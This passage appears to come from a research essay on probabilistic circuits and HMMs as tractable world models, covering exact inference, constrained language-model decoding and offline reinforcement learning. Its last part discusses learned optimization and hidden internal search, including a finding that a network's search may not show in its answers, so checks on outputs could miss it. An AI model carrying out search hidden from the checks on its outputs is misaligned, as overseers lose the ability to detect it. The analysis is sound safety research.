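On Penn Treebank, a small collection of news text, the Logit-HMM performed about as well as a two-layer Transformer. On a larger sample of Wikipedia text, the Transformer performed better. The Logit-HMM has about twice as many parameters as the HMM it replaces (12.9 million against 6.5 million with 128 states), which may explain some of its advantage over the HMM. The comparison between the two Transformers is fairer because they are the same size.

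All of these models had at most 128 states or dimensions. The Monarch circuit for Text8 has 524,288 states for 27 symbols, so a shortage of output distributions cannot explain its remaining gap.

### Whether a Logit-HMM keeps exact marginals

Zhao and colleagues suggest new output layers as a way to improve tractable models, but the Logit-HMM loses the property that makes an HMM tractable. Its prediction is

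P(v | prefix) ∝ e^(b_v) · Π_j P(state j | prefix)^(W_vj),

where the numbers W and b are learned. In an ordinary HMM, the prediction is linear in the state probabilities, so we can sum over a missing word first and predict afterwards. In the Logit-HMM, the state probabilities appear as powers, and the order matters.

Suppose a model has two states, where a is the probability of the first, and it predicts "yes" with probability a² / (a² + (1 − a)²). One earlier word is missing, and the possible words are equally likely to make a equal to 0.9 or 0.5. The model's predictions in these two cases are 0.988 and 0.5, so the correct marginal is their average, 0.744. Averaging the state first gives a = 0.7 and an incorrect prediction of 0.845.

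The direct method runs the model once for every way to fill the gaps. With three missing words and a vocabulary of 50,257, that takes about 10^14 runs.

We can show that summing over the missing words is #P-hard if each position has its own weights. Suppose each missing word has two possible values, and each choice adds some amount to the log-odds of the two states. With large output weights, the final prediction is close to 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and close to 0 otherwise. The sum then counts how many subsets of a list of numbers exceed a given total, which is a #P-complete problem. The proof doesn't cover a Logit-HMM that uses the same weights at every position, but its predictions still aren't linear in the state probabilities, so the HMM's shortcut fails there too.

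The exception is words at the end of a text, which we can always leave out because the probabilities of all possible endings add up to one. Any autoregressive Transformer also allows this. The Logit-HMM therefore gains accuracy by losing support for the queries that would make a circuit useful as a world model.

### The context bottleneck and separation rank

A model must also connect the parts of a text that depend on each other. Zhao and colleagues measure this ability with separation rank. The separation rank of a function f of two groups of variables, A and B, is the smallest number of products g(x_A) · h(x_B) that add up to f. If f is 1 when two n-bit strings are equal and 0 otherwise, its separation rank is 2^n.

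Earlier research gives a logarithm of the rank on the order of d · log d for a Transformer with d-dimensional internal states and limited depth. Zhao and colleagues derive T · log d for a circuit over T variables that follows a vtree and has up to d states per node. Since T and d are often similar in size, they conclude that circuits can match Transformers on some divisions of the variables.

Their proof gives only an upper bound for circuits, so it does not show that any circuit reaches such a rank. But the small circuit for two equal strings, whose vtree puts each bit next to its copy, reaches such a rank.

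Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of vtree matters on two kinds of random 32-symbol sequences. In the adjacent data, each random symbol appears twice in a row. In the distant data, the second half of the sequence repeats the first. They trained circuits with two vtrees, one pairing neighbouring positions and the other pairing each position with the one 16 places later. Scores are in nats per symbol, and lower is better.

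| Data | Vtree pairs neighbours | Vtree pairs distant positions | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent copies | 3.158 | 6.283 | 3.018 |
| Distant copies | 6.297 | 3.144 | 3.018 |

The scores are consistent with an alphabet of 512 symbols, for which uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 512 = 6.24 nats per symbol. After the first symbol, each sequence contains 15 new random symbols and 16 copies. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 6.24 nats on each random symbol and zero on each copy, an average of 15/31 × 6.24 = 3.018. The Transformer therefore learned the copying rule perfectly. The circuits did almost as well with a matching vtree. If all their extra loss came from the copies, they gave the correct symbol a probability of about three quarters at those positions. Circuits with the wrong vtree did no better than guessing.

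Zhao and colleagues say they scored the distant data only on the second half, where a perfect predictor's loss would be close to zero. But the Transformer's loss of 3.018 is consistent with an average over both halves. The comparison between vtrees is still informative, because a circuit with the wrong vtree would do badly under either scoring method.

Real text contains both short-range and long-range dependencies, and a Transformer can connect different positions for each text. To test whether fixed connections make models less accurate in general, Zhao and colleagues restricted some Transformers to either the adjacent or the distant layout. On Penn Treebank, the loss rose from 3.818 nats to 3.827 with the adjacent layout and to 3.871 with the distant one, which raises perplexity by about 1% and 5%. On mixed synthetic data, the adjacent layout raised the average loss from 3.077 to 3.312,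 but its results varied by 0.461 between runs. These results are weak evidence that fixed connections make models much less accurate on real text.

### Mixtures of layouts

A circuit can use more than one vtree. Zhao and colleagues joined circuits with different vtrees under one sum node, which keeps marginals tractable. They either trained the parts separately first or trained the whole mixture from scratch. The table gives the loss on new data in nats per token. UD-ATIS is a small set of sentences about air travel.

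| Data | Best single vtree | Mixture of pretrained circuits | Mixture trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent and distant copies mixed | 6.219 | 5.431 | 6.117 |
| UD-ATIS | 6.975 | 6.779 | 6.755 |
| Penn Treebank | 6.527 | 6.527 | 6.531 |

Mixing helps clearly on the synthetic data, a little on UD-ATIS and hardly at all on Penn Treebank. But the synthetic score of 5.431 is much worse than it should be. A sum node with two equal weights gives every sequence at least half the probability that its better child does, so its log-likelihood is at most ln 2 = 0.69 nats lower per sequence, or 0.02 per symbol. A mixture of the two matched circuits from the previous experiment should therefore score about 3.2. The circuits in this mixture were probably smaller or less well trained.

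The circuits for Penn Treebank were also tiny, with only eight states per node, which limits the information shared across any split to three bits. Their perplexity was about 680. This test cannot show whether a mixture of large circuits would model English well.

### Misfit and inference error

Likelihood scores measure how well a model fits the data, but a world model is also used to answer questions. As described at the start, the error in an answer comes from inference error (the difference between the reported answer and the model's exact answer) and misfit (the difference between that exact answer and the truth).

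A circuit's inference is exact apart from rounding, but its restricted structure may make it fit the data less well than other probabilistic models. Peharz describes most of those models as designed for maximal expressivity rather than tractable inference, and their answers are usually approximate.

A circuit's exact answer can be less accurate than a richer model's approximate one. Suppose a form contains one of four equally likely codes and repeats it further down. If a circuit's vtree separates the two places and only two hidden states connect them, the circuit can at best group the codes into two pairs and encode which pair occurred. Given the first code, exact inference in this circuit assigns the correct repetition a probability of 0.5, although the true probability is 1. Suppose also that a richer model contains the copying rule and its inference network returns an approximate probability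 of 0.9.

A circuit's exact answer can also be more accurate than a richer model's approximate one. In the earlier example, the alarm sounds on 1% of days, and there is a fault on 90% of those days. A circuit learned from records gives a fault probability of 0.87 when the alarm sounds. A richer model has the correct value, 0.90, but its inference network has seen few alarms in training and returns 0.60, an error of 0.30 compared with the circuit's 0.03. Because alarms are rare, this mistake adds only 0.003 bits per day to the network's average loss, so the problem would barely show in its training score. Rare evidence can mislead a circuit too, but this one happened to learn this part of the distribution well.

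A circuit's answers are consistent with one another because they all come from one joint distribution, but a network trained to output conditional probabilities may give answers that no joint distribution could produce. For example, suppose a network outputs P(jam | rain) = 0.63 and P(jam | dry) = 0.325, which implies that rain multiplies the odds of a jam by 3.5. If it also outputs P(rain | jam) = 0.70 and P(rain | no jam) = 0.28, then a jam multiplies the odds of rain by 6. These answers are inconsistent because the two factors must be equal in any joint distribution.

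*On the Complexity of the Compatibility Problem for Succinctly Encoded Conditional Distributions* (2026) proves that checking for such contradictions is intractable in general, and concludes that models must trade off tractability, flexibility and coherence. Circuits stay coherent and tractable by restricting which distributions they can represent.

### Comparisons on conditional queries

We can measure inference error and misfit separately only when we know the true answer. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) generates sequences from known HMMs with 4 or 12 hidden states, then compares the exact posterior with the predictions of language models and of an HMM fitted with expectation-maximization. The fitted HMM makes no inference error, so any difference between its predictions and the exact posterior comes entirely from misfit.

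The closest comparison on real text is in *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations* (Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues, 2025). An autoregressive language model gives the exact probability of the next token, but not the probability that a certain word will appear in the next ten tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,257, computing that probability requires summing over about 10^47 continuations. Yidou-Weng and colleagues trained an HMM on text generated by GPT-2 Large, a language model from 2019, and used the HMM to answer such queries exactly.

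The HMM's predictions clearly fit text poorly. For example, words such as "season" and "game" should be more likely after "they fired the coach after just one" than after "they fired the employee after just one", but the HMM's predictions were almost the same in both cases.

To fix this, they use GPT-2 to process the text so far and a small network to turn GPT-2's internal state into probabilities for the HMM's hidden states. The HMM then computes the probabilities of continuations as before. This lowered perplexity by 10–15% for continuations and by 60% for the next token. The calculation is still exact for the continuation, but the model can no longer sum out missing words in the earlier text, because that text is now an input to a neural network.

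In another test, the system had to write sentences containing given keywords. The table shows how often it succeeded and how closely its sentences matched human-written ones, measured by BLEU-4, a score based on shared word sequences.

| Method | Sentences that meet the constraint | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
| FUDGE, a neural network trained to predict success | 47.0% | 0.246 |
| A*esque | 98.8% | 0.282 |
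| HMM | 100% | 0.290 |
| HMM with neural reading of the prefix | 100% | 0.321 |

Here exact answers from a poor model of English guided the writing better than a neural network's approximate answers did. But to reach the perfect success rate, the HMM only has to give zero probability to next tokens that would make the constraint impossible to meet and positive probability to the rest, so its probabilities need not be accurate. The gain in BLEU-4 from 0.290 to 0.321 suggests that the HMM's poor fit to English still affected the choice among sentences that met the constraint.

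## Circuits as models of sequences and as a basis for decisions

A world model of a changing situation has to keep its probabilities up to date as observations arrive. It also has to predict what would follow from a proposed action and cope with gaps in the record. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, describe such a model by a hidden state s and a rule p(y, s′ | a, s), which gives the probability of an outcome y and a next state s′ when someone takes action a. If b(s) is the current probability of each state, the update after action a and outcome y is

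b′(s′) = (1/Z) · Σ_s p(y, s′ | a, s) · b(s),

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to one.

In an invented example, a server is unstable this morning with probability 0.2. An outage happens on 50% of the days when the server is unstable and on 5% of the days when it is stable. Overnight, an unstable server stays unstable with probability 0.8 if we leave it alone and 0.2 if we patch it. A stable server becomes unstable with probability 0.1 whether or not we patch it. If we see an outage today, the probability that the server is unstable rises from 0.2 to 0.10 / 0.14, or about 0.71.

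| Today's record | Action tonight | P(unstable tomorrow) | P(outage tomorrow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | none | 0.600 | 0.320 |
| Outage | patch | 0.171 | 0.127 |
| Missing | none | 0.240 | 0.158 |

The last row takes no extra work, because the circuit simply sets the leaf for a missing record to 1. Later evidence also changes the probabilities of earlier states. If we leave the server alone and a second outage follows tomorrow, the probability that it was already unstable today rises from 0.71 to 0.92.

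The overnight probabilities have to describe the effect of patching on the server. If we estimated them from the logs of operators who patched for unrecorded reasons, the predictions could be as misleading as the conditional probabilities in the earlier patch example.

### Repeating a time slice

A circuit can use the same small piece of graph for every time step. *Dynamic Sum Product Networks for Tractable Inference on Sequence Data (Extended Version)* (2015) calls this piece a template network. For n yes-or-no variables per step, the template has k roots and k + 2n leaves. Of these leaves, 2n are the indicators for the current step, and the other k connect to the roots of the previous copy. A separate network starts the chain, and another combines the last k roots into one output. The number of parameters does not depend on the length of the sequence.

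The HMM of wet and dry spells has this form, with one root per hidden state. Other templates can model the variables within a step in more detail, but each of the k connections covers every earlier variable, so a product node can use only one of them without breaking decomposability. The future therefore depends on the past only through k numbers, and the two can share at most log₂ k bits of information.

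*Sum-product networks: A survey* (2020) reports that one learning algorithm for repeated circuits beat HMMs on five sequence datasets and recurrent neural networks on four of them. Those comparisons predate the large text benchmarks on which circuits now trail neural models.

### Why hidden variables multiply

Most situations have more than one hidden variable, and even a few variables can require a very large k. Suppose two machines are each faulty with probability 0.1, independently, and a shared alarm rings whenever at least one is faulty. Once it rings, each machine is faulty with probability 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53. Both are faulty with probability 0.01 / 0.19 = 0.05, not the 0.28 we would get by multiplying their separate probabilities. The machines' states are therefore dependent once the alarm rings, so we have to store a probability for each combination of states.

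For 20 yes-or-no variables, that means about a million states and about 10^12 transitions per step. If each variable changes independently of the others, we can update them one at a time, which takes about 42 million multiplications per step. But the updated distribution still has a million entries, and 30 variables would need a billion.

The growth stops if the variables never affect each other and no observation depends on more than one of them. The circuit then splits into 20 small chains. We could also treat the variables as independent after every step. This would keep the calculation small, but the answers would no longer be exact for the original model.

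### How compact a world model can be

Rosas and colleagues ask how far we can shrink a world model without changing its behaviour. They want to test AI agents in simulated environments before deployment, and a smaller simulation leaves more computing power for tests. The simulation only has to reproduce the probabilities of outcomes given the agent's actions, so a test environment for a simple robot does not need to model the quantum state of the planet.

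Merging states that behave identically makes a model smaller without changing its behaviour, though the result may not be the smallest model with that behaviour. Two states can be merged if every action gives them the same outcome probabilities and the same probability of moving to each group of merged states.

To find a lower limit on the number of states a model needs, Rosas and colleagues list, for each starting state, the probability of every sequence of outcomes given the actions. They then count how many of these lists are linearly independent. If all of them are, no ordinary model with fewer states can produce the same behaviour. This resembles the rank argument for two equal strings, with the past and the future in place of the strings.

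Sometimes the count is lower than the number of states, yet no ordinary model can get down to it. Suppose a device displays two random bits and then lets us query one of them, once. An ordinary model needs four states between the display and the query, because it has to remember both bits. But only three of the states are linearly independent, since

state 11 = state 10 + state 01 − state 00.

The right-hand side gives the correct answer to either query. For the first bit, it gives 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and for the second, 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. So three numbers are enough if we allow a "probability" of −1.

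Rosas and colleagues prove that models with such negative quasi-probabilities can always shrink to the minimum size, and describe practical algorithms for shrinking them. But nobody can sample a history of states from the smaller model or say what its states mean. Squared circuits similarly trade interpretability for smaller size.

Another option is a model whose state depends only on the past, so that an agent could compute it as it goes. The smallest such model merges two histories whenever they give the same predictions for every future sequence of actions. It can be much larger than a model with hidden states. In the server example, almost every history of outages and patches gives a slightly different probability that the server is unstable, so the model may need infinitely many states. A circuit avoids this by storing two hidden states and calculating their probabilities when needed.

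These limits apply to models that reproduce the behaviour exactly. A model that tolerates small errors could be smaller.

### Judging a plan and finding the best one

Predicting the result of a given plan is a conditional query. Once we fix the actions, a model with h hidden states needs about h² multiplications per step, so evaluating a 20-day plan for the server takes around a hundred operations. But with ten possible actions each night, there would be 10^20 such plans.

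We can avoid checking them all if we always see the state. Starting from the last day, we work out the best action in each state and its value, then use those values for the day before. *Recurrent Sum-Product-Max Networks for Decision Making in Perfectly-Observed Environments* (2020) puts this calculation into a circuit. Maximum nodes represent decisions, and some leaves hold the value of an outcome. We find the best decisions by starting at the root and following the branch with the highest value at each maximum node.

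This shortcut fails when the state is hidden. Suppose a prize worth 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors, and we may open one. Choosing the best door for each location and then averaging gives a value of 1, but this assumes we know where the prize is when we choose. Since we don't, we have to average over the locations before choosing, which gives 0.5. The maximum comes after the sum, as in a marginal MAP query, which is hard in general even when marginals are easy to compute.

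Plans that react to observations are more useful than fixed plans and far more numerous. Over five nights, with ten actions to choose from each night, there are 10^5 fixed plans. If each night's choice can depend on which earlier nights had outages, a plan must specify 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 separate choices, so there are 10^31 plans.

### Offline reinforcement learning with a circuit

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns to act from recordings of earlier behaviour, without trying out actions itself. *A Tractable Inference Perspective of Offline RL* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes Trifle, a method that uses a circuit for this. The recordings contain states, actions, rewards and the return, which is the total of the rewards still to come.

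The aim is to choose actions with a high expected return that also resemble the recorded ones, since predictions about unfamiliar actions are unreliable. Liu and colleagues prove that sampling such actions is NP-hard even in a mixture of two components, one for low returns and one for high. In that model, each yes-or-no part of an action adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a high return. Finding the action with the highest expected return is easy, because we can choose each part separately. Sampling from all sufficiently good actions in proportion to their frequency is harder, because it depends on which combinations of parts add up to more than a threshold.

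Trifle therefore approximates the choice:

1. A neural network trained on the recordings proposes the parts of an action one at a time.
2. The circuit adjusts each proposal by the probability that the return V will reach a threshold v: p(a_i | s, a_<i) ∝ p_network(a_i | s, a_<i) · p_circuit(V ≥ v | s, a_≤i).
3. The program rejects actions whose expected return is too low.
4. A beam search extends several action sequences, keeps those with the highest expected returns, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps. The program then carries out the first action of the best sequence.

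The circuit is useful in the second step because it can sum out the missing parts of an incomplete action, whereas an ordinary autoregressive network would have to sample them. The third step matters because the action most likely to give a large return may have a lower expected return than another. If one action returns 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, and another always returns 50, choosing the action most likely to return at least 100 selects the first, although its expected return is only 10.

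When the recorded returns come from poor behaviour, Trifle instead adds the expected rewards over several future steps to the expected return after them. The circuit sums out the states in between, so this expectation is exact under the circuit's distribution. The probability of reaching the threshold is approximate, because Liu and colleagues treat the rewards at different steps as independent when they compute it.

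Trifle was tested on nine tasks with simulated walking and running robots. Random behaviour scores 0 on these tasks and a well-trained agent scores 100.

| Method | Average score without Trifle | Average score with Trifle |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Transformer | 78.9 | 83.1 |
| Trajectory Transformer with improved return estimates | 74.3 | 77.4 |
| Decision Diffuser, the best other method | 81.8 | – |

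Some version of Trifle has the highest score on six of the nine tasks in the published table, although Liu and colleagues count seven. They also combined Trifle with a third network, the Decision Transformer, which they had to modify for this purpose. They left out three tasks on which the modified network performed worse than the original.

The Trajectory Transformer's predicted returns closely tracked the returns it earned, so its predictions could separate good actions from bad. Yet the actions it chose ranked on average only around the 70th percentile of its own predictions. Trifle raised this figure, which suggests that the circuit improved results mainly by finding actions for which the network already predicted high returns.

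Exact sums should help more when outcomes depend more on chance. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simulated taxi that had a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. Trifle's multi-step version predicted returns more accurately than the Trajectory Transformer, which estimates them by sampling, and it also achieved higher returns. On a slippery frozen lake, Trifle still performed well as the recordings got worse, while the two Transformers' results dropped quickly.

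In another test, the program had to limit the force on the robots' feet. Trifle scored higher on average than the Trajectory Transformer on all three robots: 81.9 against 77.8, 109.6 against 100.0, and 105.1 against 103.6. The first and last differences are smaller than the variation between runs.

Trifle still depends on the circuit fitting the recordings well, and Liu and colleagues note that circuit software is slower than neural network software. Trifle also searches explicitly, since a program written by people generates and compares actions using probabilities from the circuit.

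### Steering a language model with an HMM

Trifle's second step multiplies a network's proposal by a circuit's estimate of success. The same idea can make a language model follow a constraint α, such as "the text must contain the phrase *gets cold*". If x_<t is the text so far and x_t a possible next token, the program chooses with probability

p(x_t | x_<t, α) ∝ p_LM(x_t | x_<t) · p_HMM(α | x_<t, x_t).

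The first factor comes from the language model. The second is the probability under an HMM that the finished text will meet the constraint. The language model cannot feasibly compute this probability itself.

*Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced this pairing as GeLaTo. The method samples text from the language model and fits an HMM to it by maximum likelihood, a process known as distillation. This training doesn't involve any constraints, so the same HMM works for any constraint that it can handle efficiently. The derivation assumes that, given the text so far, whether the text meets the constraint is independent of whether it is fluent. That assumption fails if the language model has already learned to follow such constraints, in which case GeLaTo uses a weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities.

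Suppose the language model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the HMM's estimates of the chance of meeting the constraint are 0.1 after the first word and 0.5 after the second. The products are 0.06 and 0.20, so the program chooses the second word with probability 0.77. If the language model's true chances of meeting the constraint were 0.2 and 0.4, the correct probability would be 0.57.

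GeLaTo handles only keywords. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) extended it to any constraint that a finite automaton can check, under the name Ctrl-G. A finite automaton reads a text one token at a time and tracks its progress with a limited number of states. To check whether a text contains "gets cold", it needs three states: nothing relevant yet, "gets" was the last word, and the phrase has appeared.

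Let g_t(z, s) be the chance of success when the HMM is in state z and the automaton in state s after t tokens. At the end of the text, g is 1 if the automaton accepts and 0 if it does not. Working backwards,

g_t(z, s) = Σ_z′ p(z′ | z) · Σ_w p(w | z′) · g_{t+1}(z′, s_w),

where s_w is the automaton's state after it reads token w. The values of g do not depend on what the language model writes, so the program can compute them once, before it starts. At each token, it then averages g over the HMM's current state probabilities.

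For n tokens, an automaton with m edges and an HMM with h states, the total time is at most proportional to n · m · h². Ctrl-G uses 32,768 hidden states, so h² is about a billion. An automaton that tracks which of five keywords have appeared needs at least 32 states, which gives about a million combinations with the HMM's states. In tests with a language model of seven billion parameters, the time per token grew in proportion to the size of the automaton. The extra time per token stayed the same as the text got longer, while the language model slowed down.

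### Measured results

On the keyword task from the previous section, Ctrl-G had a BLEU-4 score of 0.315, compared with 0.290 for GeLaTo, and both met the constraint every time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger HMM, which their more general algorithm can run efficiently on a GPU.

People also rated additions to short stories. Some additions continued a story and others filled a gap in the middle, and most had to contain given phrases, stay within a length limit, or both. To fill a gap, the language model was given only the text before it. The text after the gap was part of the constraint, so the HMM had to steer the addition to connect with it.

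| | GPT-4, continuing | Ctrl-G, continuing | GPT-4, filling a gap | Ctrl-G, filling a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 5 | 4.40 | 4.08 | 3.44 | 3.67 |
| Met the constraint | 57% | 100% | 36% | 100% |
| Met it with quality above 3 | 56% | 92% | 24% | 79% |

GPT-4 wrote better continuations but often failed to meet the constraint. The comparison dates from 2024, and newer language models may follow such instructions much more reliably.

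The HMM's nonzero probabilities matter as well as its zeros. A program that only blocks impossible tokens can write a sentence on an unrelated subject and add "in the park" at the end. Ctrl-G steered towards the phrase earlier and wrote about a man and a woman walking in the park.

No automaton defines qualities such as politeness, so *TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) replaces the automaton with a simple classifier that gives each token a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the weights. Because the score is a product of these weights, the HMM can compute its expected value over all continuations exactly. The classifier cannot recognize an insult made of individually harmless words, and it fit toxicity ratings less well than neural classifiers did.

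Weng and colleagues used TRACE to make GPT-2 Large less toxic. They compared TRACE with DPO, which retrains the language model on pairs of better and worse texts. The second column shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, and the last column shows the share of distinct word pairs.

| Method | Toxic continuations | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 |
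| DPO | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| TRACE | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| TRACE, stronger setting | 1.6% | 29.83 | 0.85 |

TRACE matched DPO without retraining the language model and kept the output more varied than DPO did. It added about 10% to the time per token, and learning a new quality took seconds. When Yidou-Weng and colleagues used a neural network to read the prefix, toxicity was similar, at 1.5%, and generation took 14% more time.

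A better HMM helped slightly. When Weng and colleagues fitted an HMM for the language model Gemma-2B to ten million samples instead of one million, the rate of toxic continuations fell from 3% to 2%, though perplexity rose from 16.78 to 17.68.

### What is exact in the pairing

| Quantity | Status |
|---|---|
| Whether the finished text meets an automaton's constraint | guaranteed, if the HMM allows some valid text of the required length |
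| The HMM's chance of meeting the constraint | exact for the HMM |
| The language model's own chance of meeting it | approximate, and only as good as the HMM's imitation |
| How often each valid text appears | approximate, for the same reason |
| Whether a text is free of toxicity | depends on the classifier as well as the HMM |

*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song et al., 2026) reduces the error in the fourth row. It multiplies the HMM by the automaton, as in the earlier count of rainy days, and uses the product to propose tokens for several texts at once. A text gains weight if it is more probable under the language model than under the proposal, and the program copies heavily weighted texts and drops others. As the number of texts grows, the results approach the language model's true distribution under the constraint, so a poor HMM mainly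 slows the process. On function calls, keyword sentences and database queries, this method took far fewer parallel texts than a common one that only blocks tokens that immediately break a rule. The common method can keep opening brackets until it has no room left to close them.

A finite automaton can track nested brackets only to a limited depth. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the calculation to automata with a stack, which can remember any number of open brackets. For each item on the stack, the method computes the joint probability that the item will be gone after a given number of tokens and that the HMM will then be in a given state.

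Even a perfect correction would only reproduce what the language model would write under the constraint, and that text may be false. The HMM also does not change how the language model computes its own probabilities, so any hidden search inside that network would remain.

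## Whether exact inference removes the pressure toward hidden search

The circuit proposal goes further than steering a language model, because it replaces the trained network that answers queries. The argument that this removes the pressure toward hidden search runs as follows:

1. Programmers write the query procedure. It is the same for every circuit and has no learned parameters of its own.
2. Its answers to marginal and conditional queries are exact for the model, so nobody trains a network to imitate the posterior.
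3. Training can reward search during inference only by adjusting whatever carries out the inference.
4. Therefore, no training signal rewards search during inference.

The first two statements hold for every smooth and decomposable circuit, and the third is plausible in general. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because the circuit's weights affect every answer and training does adjust them. How much this matters depends on what training rewards in the weights and on how much computation they can encode.

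### Conditions that favour learned search

The general worry comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches for good weights. If the network it finds is also an optimizer, they call that network a mesa-optimizer. An inference network that proposed explanations and ranked them by probability would be a mesa-optimizer.

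A toy model shows why varied tasks favour mesa-optimizers. Suppose a task comes in N kinds, each of which needs its own policy. Training has a budget of P bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. It can spend f(x) bits on building a network that does x bits of searching by itself on each case, and it spreads the rest over the N kinds. Each case then gets a total of

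(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the x with the highest total. The table uses invented values, P = 10,000 and f(x) = 10x².

| Kinds of task | Best x | Bits per case from training | Bits per case from internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 499.5 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 45 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 |

An inference network for n variables may have to handle up to 3^n query patterns. If each pattern needs its own method, the network falls well below the last row of the table. A circuit's query procedure handles every pattern without being tuned for any of them, so the variety of queries creates no pressure toward hidden search.

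Hubinger and colleagues expect several other conditions to make mesa-optimizers more likely: a preference for short descriptions, data about people (who are optimizers themselves), a large model, and memory that lasts from one step to the next. They expect a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely. A tabular model, which learns a separate output for each input, can never be a mesa-optimizer.

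A circuit falls between a table and a program in how compactly it can describe a search. A program can describe a long search in a few lines that run repeatedly. If every edge of a circuit has its own weight, a longer search needs a longer description, because each step requires more edges. An HMM has less of this protection against hidden search, because it reuses the same weights at every step and carries a hidden state forward.

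### Look-ahead in trained networks

In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued from theory rather than examples, because they expected mesa-optimizers to appear mainly in more advanced systems. Researchers have since found learned look-ahead in several networks.

The most detailed case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how it plans. The network learned by reinforcement learning, with no planner to copy. Its memory is 96 grids the size of the board, and 59 of them, the path channels, store future moves. A high value on a square means a box or the player will later leave that square in a particular direction.

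The network starts paths at the boxes and the targets, then extends them one square at a time. An obstacle produces a negative value that travels back along the path and erases its last few steps, which lets another path grow. When two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the network had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. When they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, the network solved a level on a 40 × 40 board, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. The network meets the definition of hidden search because it generates alternatives, compares them and discards some, a process that no designer specified.

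The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a hand-written tree search with a neural network that suggests moves. The network plays well even without the tree search. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues found that it represents later moves of a winning line, and that disturbing these representations makes it less likely to suggest the correct first move. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that this look-ahead extends up to three ply (a ply is one player's move).

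*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied puzzles that the network's middle layers solve but its final output gets wrong. In 8,648 such positions, the look-ahead worked much as it does in puzzles the network solves. The late layers had shifted the choice toward safer moves, and steering the network away from safety recovered 71.7% of the solutions. A network can search internally and give an answer that doesn't reflect the result, so testing only its answers could miss the search.

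Language models look ahead too, but not very far. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested them on star graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central node. Given the edges and the name of the node at the end of one branch, the model must name the first node on that branch in a single forward pass. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model must trace the path. Training scored only the final answer.

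In tests by Xu and colleagues, a Transformer with 1.6 million parameters learned to look three steps ahead without writing out the intermediate steps. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps after fine-tuning, and GPT-5.4 reached seven from examples in its prompt. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some eight-step ones, but models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than guessing. When models could write out the intermediate steps, 20 training updates were enough for them to solve 20-step problems. Newer models may look further ahead, but in these tests the main difficulty was discovering the method.

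Other evidence that language models plan is weaker evidence that they search. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) counts a language model as planning if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word. One test uses the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether "accountant" will follow. Of five Qwen-3 models, only those with at least 14 billion parameters succeeded consistently. But an HMM could pass this test with hidden states that make "an" and then "accountant" likely, without comparing alternatives.

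None of these networks learned to imitate a world model's posterior, as the inference machine of Bengio and colleagues would. The evidence shows that training can produce search when a task rewards it, but not how often an inference network would develop search or how far that search would go.

### What the likelihood still rewards

A Transformer's forward pass is also a fixed procedure that programmers wrote, and the look-ahead in these networks is in the weights. A fixed query procedure therefore can't rule out search by itself, so we have to examine what a circuit has learned in its weights.

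Programs usually fit circuits by maximizing the likelihood of recorded data. For a sequence x, the logarithm of the likelihood splits into one term per symbol:

log p(x) = Σ_t log p(x_t | x_<t).

Each term is the circuit's answer to a conditional query about the next symbol. Training therefore scores some of the circuit's answers and adjusts the weights that produce them, so step 4 of the removal argument is too strong as stated.

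Exact inference removes only part of the pressure toward hidden search. It leaves no inference error, so training can't reward clever ways of reducing that error. But training still rewards fitting the data more closely, and if planning agents produced the data, the model has to predict the results of their planning.

Leela's network shows how strong this reward can be. In the engine's training games, a tree search examines many continuations before each move, and the network learns to predict how often the search visited each option. The network therefore learned to look ahead by fitting probabilities to records of a search that ran outside it. A circuit trained on chess games, business emails or computer code would also fit the results of planning.

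But predicting the results of a search does not always require a search. Suppose two players take turns removing one, two or three stones from a pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. A program that searches the whole game will leave its opponent a multiple of four stones whenever it can. A model trained on its games can predict every winning move without looking ahead. It only needs to track the remainder when the number of stones is divided by four, which has four possible values.

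No such shortcut is known for chess. To predict a strong player's moves, a circuit would have to store good moves for a huge number of positions or compute them as it reads the game. What it can compute depends on how much information its hidden state can hold.

### How much a hidden state can hold

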